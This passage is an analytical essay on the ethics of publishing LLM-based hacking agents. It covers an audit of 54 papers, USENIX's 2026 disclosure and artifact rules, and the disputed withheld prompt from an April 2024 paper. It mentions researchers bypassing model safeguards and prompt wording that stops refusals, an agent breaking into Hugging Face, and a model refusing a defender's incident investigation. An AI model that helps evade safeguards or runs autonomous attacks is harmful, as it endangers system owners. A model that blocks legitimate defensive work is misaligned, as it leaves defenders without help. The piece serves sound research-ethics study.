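Half of the papers are therefore in the "withheld" group, but only four of those 27 give security as the reason. By the audit's totals, only nine of the other 23 acknowledge that criminals could misuse the work. Calling the remaining 14 cases a precaution would be a guess, because the researchers may have planned to sell their code or never thought about publishing it.

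The audit's table lists two Illinois papers among the four, the one from April 2024 and the one on teams of agents. Keeping code private is common in this field, but the Illinois group's reason for doing so is rare, at least in print, which weakens the group's appeal to best practice.

The exclusions also affect the figures. Leaving out benchmarks probably lowered the share of papers with public code, because researchers usually build benchmarks for others to use, and those in the 2025 version of the survey came with full code. The fall from 10 of 16 to 21 of 54 therefore doesn't show that authors became more secretive. Researchers who build pure exploit generators may withhold more than others, because their systems produce finished attacks, but the audit can't show whether they do.

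Authors released code or prompts for 68 per cent of the preprints and 40 per cent of the peer-reviewed papers from Scopus, though there were too few papers to rule out chance.

### Recognising a risk and reducing it

Thirty-one of the 54 papers (57 per cent) recognise the risk of misuse, but only eight (15 per cent) report a concrete measure against it. Far more (91 per cent) describe some protection for the authors' own test environment. That protection can stop an agent from attacking the wrong machine during an experiment, but it doesn't prevent misuse by someone who downloads the agent afterwards.

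Some ethics statements also fit badly with the results in the same paper. Happe and Cito give the example of Incalmo, a system that helps language models attack whole networks. Its developers reported full success in 5 of 10 test networks and at least partial success in 9. They wrote in their ethics section that Incalmo could do only limited harm because it had few capabilities, including just five exploits.

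Happe and Cito found a concrete countermeasure in four of the 27 papers in each group. Those in the "released" group gave defenders specific advice, while the only concrete countermeasure in the "withheld" group was withholding itself. This difference is partly a result of how they counted, which weakens it as a criticism of secrecy. Withholding code for security reasons is a countermeasure by definition, so only authors who release their code must offer something else.

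If general advice, such as a recommendation to harden systems, also counts as a countermeasure, the groups differ more, with 11 of the 27 releasing papers reporting one, compared with 7 of the 27 others. But a gap at least this large would appear in about 39 per cent of samples of this size even if release were unrelated to countermeasures. The releasing papers also acknowledge the risk of misuse more often (70 per cent, compared with 44 per cent of the others). Perhaps authors feel more need to justify publishing an attack tool than publishing only a description.

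Authors can keep their prompts private and still tell defenders what their agent's attacks look like in a server log. Without such advice, defenders learn that the threat exists but get little help in dealing with it.

Happe and Cito also found nine papers whose authors had deliberately bypassed a model's safeguards. None of these authors reported this to the company behind the model. Happe and Cito propose a common practice for such reports that gives the company time to respond before the method becomes widely known. This practice could also cover any wording in the Illinois group's prompts that keeps a model from refusing.

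### Happe and Cito's case for release

Happe and Cito publish their own agents. For *LLMs as Hackers*, written with Aaron Kaplan, they built one that starts with an ordinary account on a Linux computer and tries to gain administrator rights. They tested it on 12 virtual machines, each with one deliberate weakness. With GPT-4-Turbo, it succeeded on 33 to 83 per cent of them, depending on how it managed its memory and whether it received hints. The researchers released the agent, the test machines and the logs.

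They argue that criminals already use language models, so keeping research private won't contain the threat. But defenders can run the released tests or study the logs to learn how an agent's attack differs from a person's. In these experiments, for example, the agents issued more commands than the human testers and never changed the working directory.

The three researchers also thought the immediate risk was limited. Models that people could run on their own computers were too weak for the task, and GPT-4-Turbo was capable but expensive. It also had safeguards, though the researchers acknowledged that users could get around them.

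The logs are the strongest part of their case because they let readers check how the agent achieved its results, which readers of the April 2024 paper cannot do. Publishing them was also fairly safe. The weaknesses were mostly common configuration mistakes on machines the researchers had built themselves, so no software owner needed time to install a patch.

Their evidence about criminals is weaker. They list products such as WormGPT and FraudGPT, which sellers on the dark web advertised for deceiving people or writing malicious software. Nobody could verify the sellers' claims, and the researchers knew of no dark web product that carried out attacks autonomously. Criminals were clearly interested in language models, but this doesn't show they already had anything like the released agent.

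In the 2025 survey, Happe and Cito argued more generally that researchers can release hacking agents and their prompts, because security researchers have long published comparable tools such as sqlmap, which automates one type of attack. Researchers are more careful with an exploit for a particular flaw, and often wait for a patch before publishing it.

This treats a general agent as safer to publish than a single exploit, even though the agent still works after any one vulnerability is patched. Custom does support Happe and Cito, but that custom developed around tools that stay much the same after publication. A hacking agent can become far more capable when somebody connects it to a new model.

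### A more cautious position in 2026

Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) argue in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that hacking agents combine three kinds of uncertainty that earlier tools did not. Nobody can fully predict what an agent will do, what damage it could cause or who will use it. Metasploit, for instance, gave many more people access to exploits, but the exploits came from a fixed collection and the user chose the target.

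A general hacking agent has no single maintainer to warn, so Happe and colleagues call coordinated disclosure "practically infeasible" for the agent itself. They still expect researchers to report any new flaws the agent finds.

An agent can also become more capable after its release. Happe and colleagues report that Cochise, another agent from Happe and Cito, improved by a factor of 16 to 25 with the models that appeared around November 2025. A developer who had released an agent's code, judging it harmless because the agent rarely succeeded, would have had to reconsider that judgment but could no longer have recalled the code.

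The three researchers imagine a developer who builds good safeguards into an agent, and a user who then connects the agent to a stronger model that gets past them. They think it would be wrong to blame the developer in hindsight if nobody could have foreseen this. That defense is reasonable for an agent released in 2023, but it is a poor excuse now that everyone has seen models improve several times. The checklist in the 2026 audit therefore includes an item where authors explain how better models would change their assessment of the risk.

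In 2025, Happe and Cito suggested that greater autonomy called for safeguards, such as having a person approve dangerous actions, instead of secrecy. But Happe and colleagues now point out that human approval only prevents accidents, because a criminal can approve the attack.

They conclude that researchers should withhold a tool if it lowers the barrier for criminals significantly more than it helps defenders. Their clearest case is a research model that could sabotage critical infrastructure without human help. They would test it only in isolation and not publish it openly. For work that improves both attack and defence, they recommend keeping the attack components behind access controls. They do not explain how researchers should measure a tool's effects on criminals and defenders, a gap that also weakened both sides of the dispute over the April 2024 paper.

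Happe and colleagues cite a July 2026 news report that someone used an open-source agent to attack Thailand's finance ministry. This is somewhat better evidence of misuse than talk on criminal forums about HexStrike-AI, although it doesn't show that the attacker would have failed without the agent.

Restrictions can hurt defenders too. Happe and colleagues describe a case in which an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face wanted to use Anthropic's Opus to investigate, but the model's safeguards blocked the request, so the company had to use an open-weight model instead.

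Happe and colleagues demand that authors name the exact model versions they used and test at least two models to separate the agent's contribution from the model's. Both practices would help with checking results even when a prompt stays private. Fang and colleagues tested ten models in April 2024 but did not identify the exact version of GPT-4.

### Ethics rules at the conferences

Conferences can enforce such demands because they decide which papers to accept. The four leading ones in computer security are USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), ACM CCS and NDSS. Happe and Cito condensed the ethics rules in the 2026 calls for papers into seven items:

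1. a section with its own heading on ethics;
2. an analysis of the people and organisations affected;
3. a comparison of benefits and harms;
4. measures to reduce the harms, and an account of those that remain;
5. an assessment of possible misuse;
6. where people or outside systems are involved, a report on review by an ethics board;
7. where the research uncovers new flaws, disclosure to the vendors.

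The conferences do not apply all seven in the same way. USENIX Security and IEEE S&P, for example, require the separate section. The paper template for ACM CCS 2026 refers authors to USENIX's ethics policy for detailed guidance and states that approval from an institution's ethics board is neither strictly necessary nor always enough.

Most of the 54 papers predate these rules and would not have met them. Only 37 per cent have a separate ethics section, and 7 per cent weigh harms against benefits and explain the decision to go ahead. Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will add much protection, since authors can satisfy most of them by describing harms without reducing them. They suggest that conferences ask authors directly what they have released and how defenders can protect themselves.

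None of the seven items requires authors to publish their code. USENIX's rule on sharing is part of a separate open science policy, so a conference that adopts the USENIX ethics policy does not automatically adopt that rule.

### The duty to share at USENIX Security

USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) requires two appendices of up to one page each. In one of them, "Ethical Considerations", authors must discuss everyone the research or its publication might affect and the harms they have not been able to reduce. They must explain separately why they did the research and why they decided to publish it. USENIX reminds them that the right decision is sometimes not to publish.

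It also expects authors to report a new flaw to the people responsible as soon as they discover it. Authors who have not done so by submission need a convincing ethical argument for the delay, or reviewers may reject the paper.

Authors must use the "Open Science" appendix to list every artifact that reviewers need to evaluate the paper's contribution, including data sets, scripts and source code. USENIX (2024) introduced the policy for the 2025 conference, asking authors to make their results public or explain why they could not. For 2026, it made the artifact deadline earlier, so reviewers should already have the artifacts when they read the submission.

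Authors can still withhold an artifact if they explain why. USENIX's examples of valid reasons include licensing restrictions and the need "to prevent adversarial methods from being used adversarially before defenses are deployed". An author could give the second reason for withholding a hacking prompt, but would have to say which defence is missing.

USENIX Security's artifact page, *Ethics and open science policy*, sounds stricter than the call for papers. According to the page, the conference will immediately reject a paper if its artifacts aren't shared publicly and permanently, even if the paper has already been conditionally accepted. Since the call allows exceptions, this presumably applies to authors who have no accepted reason for withholding artifacts.

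The call is less clear about whether authors can show a sensitive prompt only to the reviewers. It says that authors must explain if artifacts cannot be available "during review or after publication", which suggests that they may be able to share an artifact during review without publishing it. But it also makes acceptance conditional on any artifact provided at submission remaining publicly available. An author would be wise to ask the chairs before uploading the prompt.

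The duty to share doesn't always conflict with caution. In 2024, USENIX Security published PentestGPT, an early system that uses language models to test security, and its developers released the full code. USENIX also invites papers that repeat earlier experiments or investigate why a result fails to replicate. A group that wanted to do either with the Illinois result would still need the prompt.

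### The April 2024 paper under the 2026 rules

Fang and colleagues released their paper before USENIX's current rules existed, so they did not break them. Applying those rules to the paper still shows which parts of the secrecy a reviewer could now question.

| USENIX's requirement in 2026 | What the April 2024 paper offers | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of those affected | A warning about criminal misuse, in an analysis that Happe and Cito rate as partial | More detail needed |
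| Reasons for the decision to publish | OpenAI's request and an appeal to best practice | Insufficient without a comparison of harms and benefits |
| Measures against harm | Tests in a sandbox, a report to OpenAI and a withheld prompt | Acceptable if the authors also discuss the remaining harms |
| Disclosure of new flaws | Flaws that were already public | Nothing to report to the software vendors |
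| Artifacts shared, or reasons for withholding them | A reason for withholding the prompt, but none for the agent code | Insufficient |

Fang and colleagues' appeal to best practice, which relied on precedents from past work, would have been a particular problem at USENIX. USENIX tells authors that following a procedure from past work is not enough, because small differences between cases can lead to different conclusions.

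Kang admitted that the work technically violated OpenAI's terms of service, but USENIX's rules would not have disqualified the paper for that. USENIX expects authors to have considered the risks of such a violation and concluded that it was appropriate, though it lets them keep the details of their reasoning private.

Fang and colleagues could probably have used the exemption for the prompt. OpenAI's request alone would not have been enough, because USENIX asks for reasons and the company's were known only secondhand. The authors would have had to argue that the prompt made attacks easier and that a defence was coming. That defence could have been a change that made GPT-4 refuse the prompt, but not patches for the 15 flaws.

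Withholding everything else would have been harder to justify. The authors would have needed to explain what an attacker could gain from the short agent code without the prompt. Reviewers could also have asked for the scoring criteria and for logs with the prompt removed, neither of which an exemption for the prompt would have covered.

The exemption also refers to the time before defences are deployed, so it justifies a delay better than permanent secrecy. If the authors had named a change to GPT-4 as the missing defence, reviewers could have asked them to release the prompt once OpenAI made that change, or on a fixed date if OpenAI had not made it by then.
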